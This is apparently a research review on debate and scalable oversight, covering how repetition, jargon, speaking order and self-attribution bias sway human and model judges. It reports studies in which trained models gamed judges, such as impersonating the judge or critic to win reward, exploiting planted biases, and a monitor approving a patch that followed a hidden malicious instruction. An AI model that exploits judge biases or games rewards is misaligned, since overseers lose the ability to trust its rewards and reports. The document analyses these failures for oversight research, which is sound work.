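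| Bias | What the rewritten side does | Shift towards that side in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Presents one reason as the starting point and returns to it in the rebuttal | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Verbosity | Adds another reason with its own supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
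| Overlooked fallacies | Relies on one of seven fallacies, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| All four together | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker's side was rewritten, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's side was. The overall shift toward the rewritten side is half the difference, or 8.6 points. This shift, which combines all four biases, is clearly above zero. The shifts for the individual biases are not, and they don't differ significantly from one another.

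Anchoring comes closest to repetition. The anchored side highlights one interpretation of the evidence at the start of its accusation and again at the start of its rebuttal. But its instructions discouraged mere repetition and required it to answer the opponent, so the judge rereads the favoured point as part of a comparison with the other side's evidence. The interval is also wide, running from a small loss to a gain of 20 points. Begging the question, one of the seven fallacies, restates a conclusion as if it were proof, but the results combine it with the other six.

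The verbosity result is the largest of the four but the weakest evidence of bias. Most of the padding tests on language model judges added words without adding facts, but here the longer side gave a second relevant reason. The judges hadn't read the underlying story, so this reason was new evidence to them, even though, as Liu and colleagues point out, the evidence in the story never changed. A sound judge should usually move towards the side that provides more evidence.

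Few judges recognised the bias in the rewritten side. Of the 74 who read an anchored debate, 6 later chose the correct description of the technique. Across all four biases, 88 of 297 judges correctly named the biased side. Of those 88, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. Recognising a bias may protect against it, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a side have a reason to call it biased.

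### Whether the results support the title

The experiment shows that rewriting one side of a debate can change people's verdicts, but the paper's title claims much more. The researchers kept the other side's speeches word for word from the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy, translated the jargon or complained that a point had come up before. In a debate, such replies are meant to protect the judge. The other side couldn't respond to the manipulation here, although Liu and colleagues write that presentation can sway people even when the other side has an opportunity to respond.

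It is also hard to say how much of the 8.6-point shift comes from the four techniques, because the researchers selected the rewritten debates for persuasiveness. Six language models judged every rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. A rewrite could pass this filter by being persuasive for reasons other than the four techniques. If the researchers had reworded speeches with no bias in mind and applied the same filter, the surviving versions might also have moved people, but the study did not include this control.

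In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. Rewriting the first speaker's side didn't increase this share (66.9%), while rewriting the second speaker's side reduced it to 49.7%. So only the second speaker seems to have gained from rewriting. But the figure for plain debates comes from just 72 people and could be off by about 10 points either way, so the first speaker may also have gained a little.

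Accuracy was about 51% in both the plain and the rewritten debates. The rewriting helped the true side as often as the false side, so accuracy didn't fall. The published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side had the manipulation and about 43% when the false side had it. A dishonest debater could therefore benefit from these techniques against an honest one that doesn't use them. But judges did no better than chance in the plain debates, so this experiment can't show that biases ruin a form of debate that otherwise works. It also doesn't test whether debaters would learn such techniques in training, or whether the false side would learn them more readily.

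### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues also report that speaking order had a large effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference of 21.5 points (95% interval 11.6 to 31.5). They chose the biased side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, a difference of 16.6 points (5.5 to 27.6).

Both comparisons reflect the same preference for the first speaker. When the true side spoke second, accuracy was 41%, so the first speaker won 59% of those debates despite being wrong. The first speaker won 63% when right, only about 4 points more. The second comparison adds nothing new. In the rewritten debates, the first speaker won 58% of the time overall and the second speaker 42%. Adding the 8.6-point shift to each gives the observed 67% and 50%.

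It is less clear that speaking first caused this preference. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the researchers never swapped the order within a story, so the 63% and 41% come from different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the true side spoke first in the two easiest stories. The reported p-value, below 0.001, treats the 369 verdicts as independent even though they concern only four stories.

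The six language models' verdicts are weak evidence that the effect in people is real. On the plain debates, the models chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so the first speakers' cases weren't obviously stronger. But the models could have been biased toward whoever spoke last.

### Debate against a single advocate

Two other studies measured whether debate helps people reach the right answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants accepted mainstream science on the pandemic, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued both sides in debate and one side in consultancy, citing sources in both. Participants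 could question it over three rounds.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, to 60.0%. Participants were therefore 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream participants and 4.7 among sceptics, though the gap among sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Sceptics improved from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate, but they also improved with consultancy. These results cover only COVID-19 claims, because only language models judged the study's climate claims.

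In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less contested questions about ten developments in science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech. Each person judged one debate or one consultancy, giving an answer and a confidence rating before and after. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

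Averages like these can hide how many people changed their minds in each direction. Both papers give enough detail to count the changes:

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
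| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected mistakes at least as often as debate did, but people abandoned far fewer right answers with debate. A likely reason is that nobody contradicts a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started out right kept the right answer only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

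Each study has a weakness that the other partly covers. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the same 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Careful judges might keep their right answers under any method. Carro and colleagues used different people for the two methods, but their debate group started below 50%, so guessing would have raised its accuracy. Guessing doesn't fit the changes, though, because 19 of the 23 people who switched moved to the right answer, compared with about 13 or 14 expected if they had switched at random. The direct comparison between methods is weaker evidence, since the final gap of 9 points has a standard error of about 8.

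### Confidence without accuracy

An unopposed advocate, called a consultant, also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with a consultant and from 58 to 68 with a debate. A consultant argues for the same answer in every round, so repetition may contribute to this rise, but the consultant's reasons could also produce it.

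Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy using the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the score for always reporting 50%.

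Confident judges are more likely to be right in some debates, but not in all. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. In the detective debates, people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. When judges talked in group chats after the debate, their confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

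### Why the findings are compatible

Debate can help people and still leave them open to manipulation. If people reach 70% accuracy with debate, as in the COVID-19 study, and only the wrong side uses a technique that lowers accuracy by 8.6 points, accuracy would fall to about 61%. That is barely above the 60% for consultancy in that study. As with repetition, the effects would roughly cancel out if both sides used the technique equally.

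The topics also gave the debaters different material. In the COVID-19 debates, they could cite outside sources, and a judge who doubted a claim could ask about it. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater could name Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Carro and colleagues also required debaters on the false side to stay consistent with a false general belief, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debater on that side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Opponents can refute this position with one well-known fact, so these debates may make correction look easier than it would be against a debater without that requirement.

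The detective debaters could use only the facts in a single story. The researchers also chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the full story had found most suspicious, so both sides had a plausible case. Heel marks and large pockets each suggest a thief, and a judge who hasn't read the story has little basis for deciding which matters more. It isn't surprising that accuracy was near 50% and that presentation mattered. On questions like these, repeating a point might well sway people more than it would in a debate that an outside fact can settle.

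### People and models as judges

Studies differ on whether people or models are better judges. In the COVID-19 debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, although GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it played a participant whose background the debaters knew. In the reading debates run by Khan and colleagues, people did better than GPT-4-Turbo, with up to 88% accuracy. In the science debates, all five proprietary models ended well above the human judges. Liu and colleagues planned a comparison but dropped it. Their debates would have been unsuitable anyway, because the researchers had selected them for their effect on models.

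The title of the paper by Carro and colleagues refers to *changes* in accuracy, and these depend heavily on where a judge starts. Their results for judges with no assigned beliefs allow a closer comparison:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
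| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and people both lost about one in ten of their right answers. Claude looks like the clearest contrast with people because it had many more right answers to lose. Even if it had corrected mistakes at the human rate of 35%, its accuracy would have fallen to about 82%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did better than people in both columns, although there were few wrong answers and the claims that a model gets wrong may be unusually hard. The results don't support a general rule that people correct themselves through debate and models don't.

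Carro and colleagues assigned false beliefs to model judges so that they would start out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. But the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been staying in character, so these judges are poor substitutes for people who are sincerely mistaken.

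The title fits the small open models better. Without assigned beliefs, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B and from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, though only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Speaking order explains much of the fall. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first in each round and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The researchers presented the same debates in both orders, so differences in difficulty can't explain these gaps, though they might explain the gap among the people who judged the detective debates. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for order effects only with assigned beliefs, and it showed no significant preference for either speaking position.

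## Models judging their own answers and their own side of a debate

A model assessing its own answer usually sees its claim again because the answer is still in the context. A debater in its last round can reread every speech it has made. Rereading an answer gives a model no new evidence if it answered without reasoning. But if the answer summarises reasoning that is no longer in the context, it makes sense for the model to trust it a little more.

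### Seeing the first answer again

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing its own first answer affects a model's confidence. The researchers mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities by choosing between two numbers, and they recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then prompted it again for a final answer, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx".

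The second prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no answer.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after opposing advice, and never after agreeing advice or no advice.

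Part of this gap is trivial, because a model can't choose to keep an answer that is hidden from it. The published averages imply that Gemma switched about 12% of the time when its answer was hidden and it got no advice. Nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to switch, so these changes come from random sampling and small differences in wording. Confidence is a better measure. With no advice, Gemma's average confidence in its first choice barely changed when the answer was hidden, but rose by 21 percentage points when the answer was visible.

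Three other models showed the same bias:

| Model | Drop in changes of mind when the answer is visible (points) | Changes after opposing advice, hidden | Changes after opposing advice, visible | Gain in confidence from seeing the answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable |

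The largest drop was in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Relying on its first answer was also most justified for this model, because the published second prompt includes that answer but not the reasoning behind it. GPT-4o was the exception. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones, but with opposing advice it changed most of its answers in both conditions.

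The paper also found that, with its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after opposing advice by 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while its response to supporting advice was only about 10% too large. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's odds of being right should fall from 4:1 to 12:7, which is a confidence of about 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

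Gemma tended to follow an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than chance on a two-option question, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. The same model can therefore appear resistant to changing its answer when nobody objects, yet change it when asked only "Are you sure?".

### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

Repetition is unlikely to explain these results, even though the model meets its answer again when that answer is visible. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias had gone. Repetition should have had the same effect whichever model was named as the source, because the context contained the same answer.

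Gemma gave more weight to the less informative evidence. Its confidence rose a lot when it saw its own earlier answer, which carries no new information. Agreement from a second model made no difference, even though it is informative if that model does better than guessing. However, the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown and included an invitation to change "the original answer of LLM 1", which may have encouraged Gemma to answer the question afresh.

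The researchers also tested for copying with a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even one of two numbers. They replaced its first answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time and changed its real answers 8.8% of the time. A model that copied blindly would have kept both equally often.

But copying could also work by multiplying the odds of the visible answer, and that effect would show least on easy questions. If seeing an answer multiplied its odds by 20, an answer at 60% would rise to 97%, while an answer at 0.1% would rise only to 2%. The relabelling experiment is better evidence against copying because it used the hard questions.

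Two papers from 2026 suggest that a model's judgment of an answer depends on whose turn in the conversation contains it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Across six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. They tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model hadn't necessarily chosen any of them.

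Models varied widely around these averages. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B was 1.5 points more confident in "its own" answers, and Qwen3-30B was 35 points more confident. Some of the gap may also come from distrust of the user, since people who ask a model to check an answer often doubt it. Testing answers attributed to a neutral document would help separate distrust of the user from extra trust in the model's own answers. Confidence matched accuracy better when the answer was presented as the user's, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting a model's answers to it this way whenever someone wants a confidence rating.

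Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar leniency in models that check code and computer actions for mistakes and risks. The models rated an action either as a follow-up in the conversation where they had taken it or in a new one where the user presented it. When GPT-5 rated its own software patches in a new conversation, it rated a working patch higher than a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the original conversation, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. Ratings of broken patches rose most.

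In one test, staying in the same conversation made a model five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so a statement about authorship doesn't seem to create the bias. In Gemma's case, though, a statement was enough to remove it. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent for actions by people or other models. Developers who test a monitor on ready-made examples will therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work.

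The pattern also appears in other tasks. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from research on people and found that models may remember or evaluate options in ways that favour their earlier choices.

### From confidence to action

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that models use their confidence when deciding what to do, so extra confidence can do harm. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They measured the difference between the model's internal activity when it was confident and when it wasn't, then added that difference to its activity on new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to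 53.7%, because it attempted questions it would otherwise have skipped.

That experiment is relevant because whatever inflates a model's confidence can also make it less likely to abstain when it should, although the experiment did not repeat any claims. In GPT-4o, a 10-point gain in confidence went with a fall of about 12 points in the probability of abstaining. If the 14-point gain in confidence that GPT-4o showed after seeing its own answer had the same effect, that probability would fall by about 17 points. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different questions.

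### Two debaters who both expect to win

A debater has more of its own text to reread than a model with a one-letter answer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models. After each round, the debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 72.9 after the first round to 77.7 after the second and 83.3 after the third.

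If one side has to win each debate, half of all debaters lose, so their ratings of their own chances should average 50%. Both sides of a single debate could reasonably go above 50% if each had information the other lacked, but over many debates accurate ratings would still average 50%. The first ratings were therefore about 23 points too high on average and the last ones 33 points too high, no matter who judged the debates or how well. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

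The Brier score gives an idea of the cost. Two debaters who both report 83.3% will average

½ × [(0.833 − 1)² + (0.833 − 0)²] = 0.36

whichever of them wins, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get if both reported 50%.

Differences in the models' abilities can't explain the rise, because confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated copies of themselves. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The arguments can't justify the rise either, because a good argument for one side lowers the other side's chances by the same amount.

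Debaters might grow more confident because they restate their case. By the last round, a debater's context contains two earlier speeches in its own turns, and the experiments on visible answers suggest that models trust such text too much. Meeting counter-arguments might also raise confidence, if a debater writes a reply to each objection and then overrates the reply. Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence too far, but that result may not apply to debaters, because the adviser was a supposedly neutral model with a known accuracy and Gemma didn't have to write a rebuttal. A debater also has instructions to win, so growing confidence may simply be part of playing an advocate.

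Prasad and Nguyen's design can't separate these causes, because every rating follows a new speech by the same model and every debater has an opponent. One follow-up could have the debater repeat its opening speech word for word in each round, with no opponent. A rise in its ratings would then point to restatement. Another could have the debater read its opponent's new speeches without writing any more of its own. A rise there would be hard to explain by restatement. A fresh copy of the debater could also read the transcript and estimate how likely the debater is to win. If those estimates averaged about 50%, the debaters' excess confidence would come from having a side rather than from the speeches.

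### Measuring how much a model copies

Copying has come up several times as a rival explanation, usually without being measured. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured it in small models that use software tools. When such a model issues a faulty command, the program running it normally adds the command and its error message to the context and lets the model try again. In all six models Gumaan tested, the same command became more likely after this, although the error message should have made it less likely.

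To find out why, Gumaan calculated the probability of the failed command in three contexts that were otherwise identical. The first had no record of the attempt. The second contained the command and a neutral reply, which said nothing about whether it had worked. The third contained the command and the error message. The differences between them split the total effect in two:

effect of being in the context = ln P(command, neutral reply) − ln P(command, no record)

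effect of marking it as failed = ln P(command, error message) − ln P(command, neutral reply)

The unit is the *nat*, a difference of one in the natural logarithm of a probability. One nat multiplies a probability by *e*, or about 2.72. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the average effects on tool commands were

9.91 + 4.00 = 13.91 nats

The command was about 20,000 times (e^9.91) as likely when it appeared in the context. Marking it as failed should have made it less likely, but instead made it another 55 times (e^4.00) as likely. A command marked as failed was therefore about 1.1 million times as likely as the same command when it was absent from the context.

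This increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because any exact string of words starts out very improbable. A command with a probability of one in a billion would rise to about one in 900. The average increase was 0.94 nats per token, so each token's probability grew by a factor of about 2.6 on average. The failed command's share of the probability rose from 1% to 60% when Gumaan compared it with only three alternatives, including the correct command.

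Averaged over models and tasks, presence in the context accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message may have raised the probability further because it named the tool and the faulty part again. In a second task, repairing short programs, error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but this reduction was far too small to offset the copying.

Each further repeat added less, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. For the same Qwen model, a second record of the failed command added 3.61 nats (a factor of 37), and a third added another 1.17 (a factor of 3). Telling two of the models not to repeat a failed command made no measurable difference. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed most of the effect.

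A model can also repeat an answer it can't see. When Gumaan deleted the failed attempt from the context, the share of Qwen's failed commands that exactly repeated an earlier one rose from 31% to 80%. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the same context produced the same mistake. A model that repeats its first answer therefore hasn't necessarily been influenced by seeing it, and tests of self-evaluation need a version with the answer hidden.

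The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to all six models has the effect reaching zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rightly does not treat the 38 billion figure as a prediction, and the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown.

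The figures also describe what a model writes rather than what it judges to be true. Copying poorly explains a debater's rising confidence, because a debater that copied its earlier rating of 73 would give 73 again, not 83.

### Self-preference is a separate bias

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own style of output, and it can appear even when the judge sees the text for the first time in a new conversation. Tests for it compare different answers, one of them written by the judge, whereas the experiments on visible answers keep the answer fixed and change how it is presented to the model. Khullar and colleagues summarise recent evidence that models systematically favour their own outputs and those of closely related models. Some of this preference is legitimate, since a stronger model may write the better answer. But they also cite tests with checkable answers, in which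 self-preference did the most harm when the judge's own answer was wrong. One proposed cause is that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, as their own text tends to be. If that is right, repetition could raise scores in the same way, because repeated text is also more predictable.

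## What repetition effects mean for scalable oversight

Repetition matters most for oversight when it helps wrong answers more than right ones. A toy model shows when that would happen in a debate. Its weights are invented, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in real judges.

### A toy debate

Two debaters have four turns each, and the judge starts at even odds. Each argument raises the judge's *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the odds) for its side by a fixed amount. The true side has four fairly good arguments, while the false side has one good argument and three weak ones. The false side can use all four or make the good one four times. Each repeat adds 0.4 to its log-odds, although it contains no new evidence.

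| Turn | True side | False side, four arguments | False side, one argument repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

If repeats added nothing, the false side would use all its arguments. The log-odds for the true answer would be 2.9 − 1.5 = 1.4, and the judge's confidence in it would be

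1 / (1 + e^−1.4) = 80%

When repeats add 0.4, the false side does better by repeating itself, which shrinks the difference to 0.7 and lowers the judge's confidence in the true answer to 67%. The true side has no reason to repeat itself, because even its weakest argument adds 0.5.

In consultancy, when a lone consultant argues for the false answer, the judge's confidence in that answer reaches 82% without repetition and 90% with it. When the consultant argues for the true answer, the judge's confidence reaches 95% either way. With repetition, the judge therefore ends up almost as confident in the false answer as in the true one.

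Equal repetition cancels out in the debate as long as neither side drops an argument to make room for it. Under a word limit, though, repeats replace other arguments. If both sides made their best argument four times, they would tie at 2.2 and the judge would be back at 50%.

A debater benefits from repeating an argument when the repeat would move the judge more than their next new argument. The side that runs out of good arguments first therefore gains more from repetition. That will often be the side defending the false answer, but a true answer can also be hard to defend in a few words, and then repetition would help the side defending it.

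The result depends heavily on how much a repeat is worth. A repeat worth 0.1 changes nothing, and at 0.2 the judge's confidence in the true answer is still 77%. At 0.7 the true side starts repeating itself too, and confidence falls to 52%. Confidence falls less if each further repeat counts for less, as it did in the small models that Hu and colleagues tested. If the false side's first repeat is worth 0.4, its second 0.2 and its third 0.1, the judge's confidence ends at 73%.

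### When the opponent points it out

A debater can respond to repetition by telling the judge that its opponent has made the same point four times. In the toy debate, the true side has to use a turn to do this, so it gives up its weakest argument and its total drops to 2.4. If the judge then disregards all three repeats, the false side drops to 1.0 and the judge's confidence returns to 80%. If the judge only halves their weight, its confidence is 69%, barely better than with no objection. The objection helps the true side only if it removes more than 0.5 of the 1.2 that the repeats added. When both sides write simultaneously, neither can answer a repeat made in the last round.

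Judges may or may not act on such an objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped in the pairings where the judge checked the critic's claims and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, an objection about repetition should be easier to check than one about a bug, since the judge only has to look back through the transcript.

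People can also notice a tactic without discounting it. In the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues, nearly half of the people who spotted the manipulated side still chose it.

### When verdicts become rewards

In a one-off debate, the verdict is still correct if repetition lowers the judge's probability for the true side from 80% to 67%. But if debaters are trained with the judge's probability for their side as the reward, the debater arguing the false side has raised its reward from 20% to 33% by repeating itself.

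Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer in training teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. A repetition effect like the one in the toy consultancy would have the opposite effect, because it makes only the wrong answer more acceptable.

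Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a model learns to exploit a known bias. They treat a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

They then planted a bias by adding 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praise of itself. In six of eight settings, the model they trained learned to use the feature. Its reward kept climbing while its score from the judge without the planted bias stalled or fell. The model learned features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. Repetition wasn't among the planted biases, but the same method would work for it.

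A model can learn to exploit a judge's bias only if it happens to produce the behaviour the bias favours. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that the flaw a model exploits first is usually the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already shows the behaviour and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Debaters already repeat themselves a lot, so if the judge rewarded repetition, training would have plenty of it to reinforce.

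The habit would probably spread beyond the training questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using various graders across 814 training runs. When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

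Errors about a whole kind of question did carry over. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, and Llama-3.1-8B then declined to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known. Errors about the form of an answer also spread. A grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers on new questions in all eight runs. A debater can restate a claim on any topic, so repetition is also a matter of form, and I expect it to spread in the same way. Adding judges may not help if they share the error. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 capitals.

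*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* shows these pressures in an actual debate. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer.

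This success required word limits. In early trials without them, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won on almost every problem, which the researchers attribute to the judge's verbosity bias. Longer messages leave room for repeated claims as well as filler, so repetition could have contributed.

The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. The researchers told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it argued against them as much as a version told to argue against every answer. Telling debaters not to repeat themselves, as Khan and colleagues did, might therefore stop working once training rewards repetition.

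### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Debate training is supposed to make the system honest enough that its remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. The argument depends on the judge rewarding correct answers reliably enough.

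Buhl and colleagues assume that random judging errors will cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic errors. A repetition effect is a systematic error. In the toy debate, averaging a thousand verdicts would remove the noise but still leave the judge at 67% instead of 80%.

The judge in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a model that simulates human judgement, so their case needs one bound on people's systematic errors and another on how far the simulation departs from what people would say. A perfect simulation would satisfy the second bound and still show the illusory truth effect as strongly as people do. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates with known answers as evidence for the first bound, but they don't know how much systematic error is acceptable, and they name cognitive biases as a likely remaining weakness.

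Trial debates could also give false reassurance. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why a low error rate on ordinary questions may not hold for the questions that trained debaters steer towards. Suppose very repetitive debates mislead the judge half the time. If they make up 2% of trial debates, they add one percentage point to the judge's error rate, but if training raises their share to 80%, they add 40 points.

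The post suggests letting the debater who argues against a claim overrule the judge on a small share of questions. A claim then wins only if the case for it holds up no matter which answers that debater overrules within that share. This would protect against a repetition effect confined to a few questions, but not against one that affects most of a debate. The share also has to be measured against a well-chosen set of questions, and the post leaves open how to choose that set.

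In the debate protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one model breaks its case into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. A judge who is shown only a small part of the argument sees less repetition. But if two subclaims make the same point in different words, combining them as independent evidence counts that point twice. More generally, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

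Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, are more encouraging about judges. On three of their four question sets, stronger models were better judges, while the debaters' success hardly depended on their general ability. But they leave aside the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Repetition could give this advantage to a position that has one memorable argument.

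### Taking out the repeats

The simplest remedy is to delete repeated claims before the judge reads the debate. In the toy model, a false side that made one argument four times would be left with 1.0, and the judge would give the true answer 87%. Repeating an argument would then be worse for a debater than making a weak new one.

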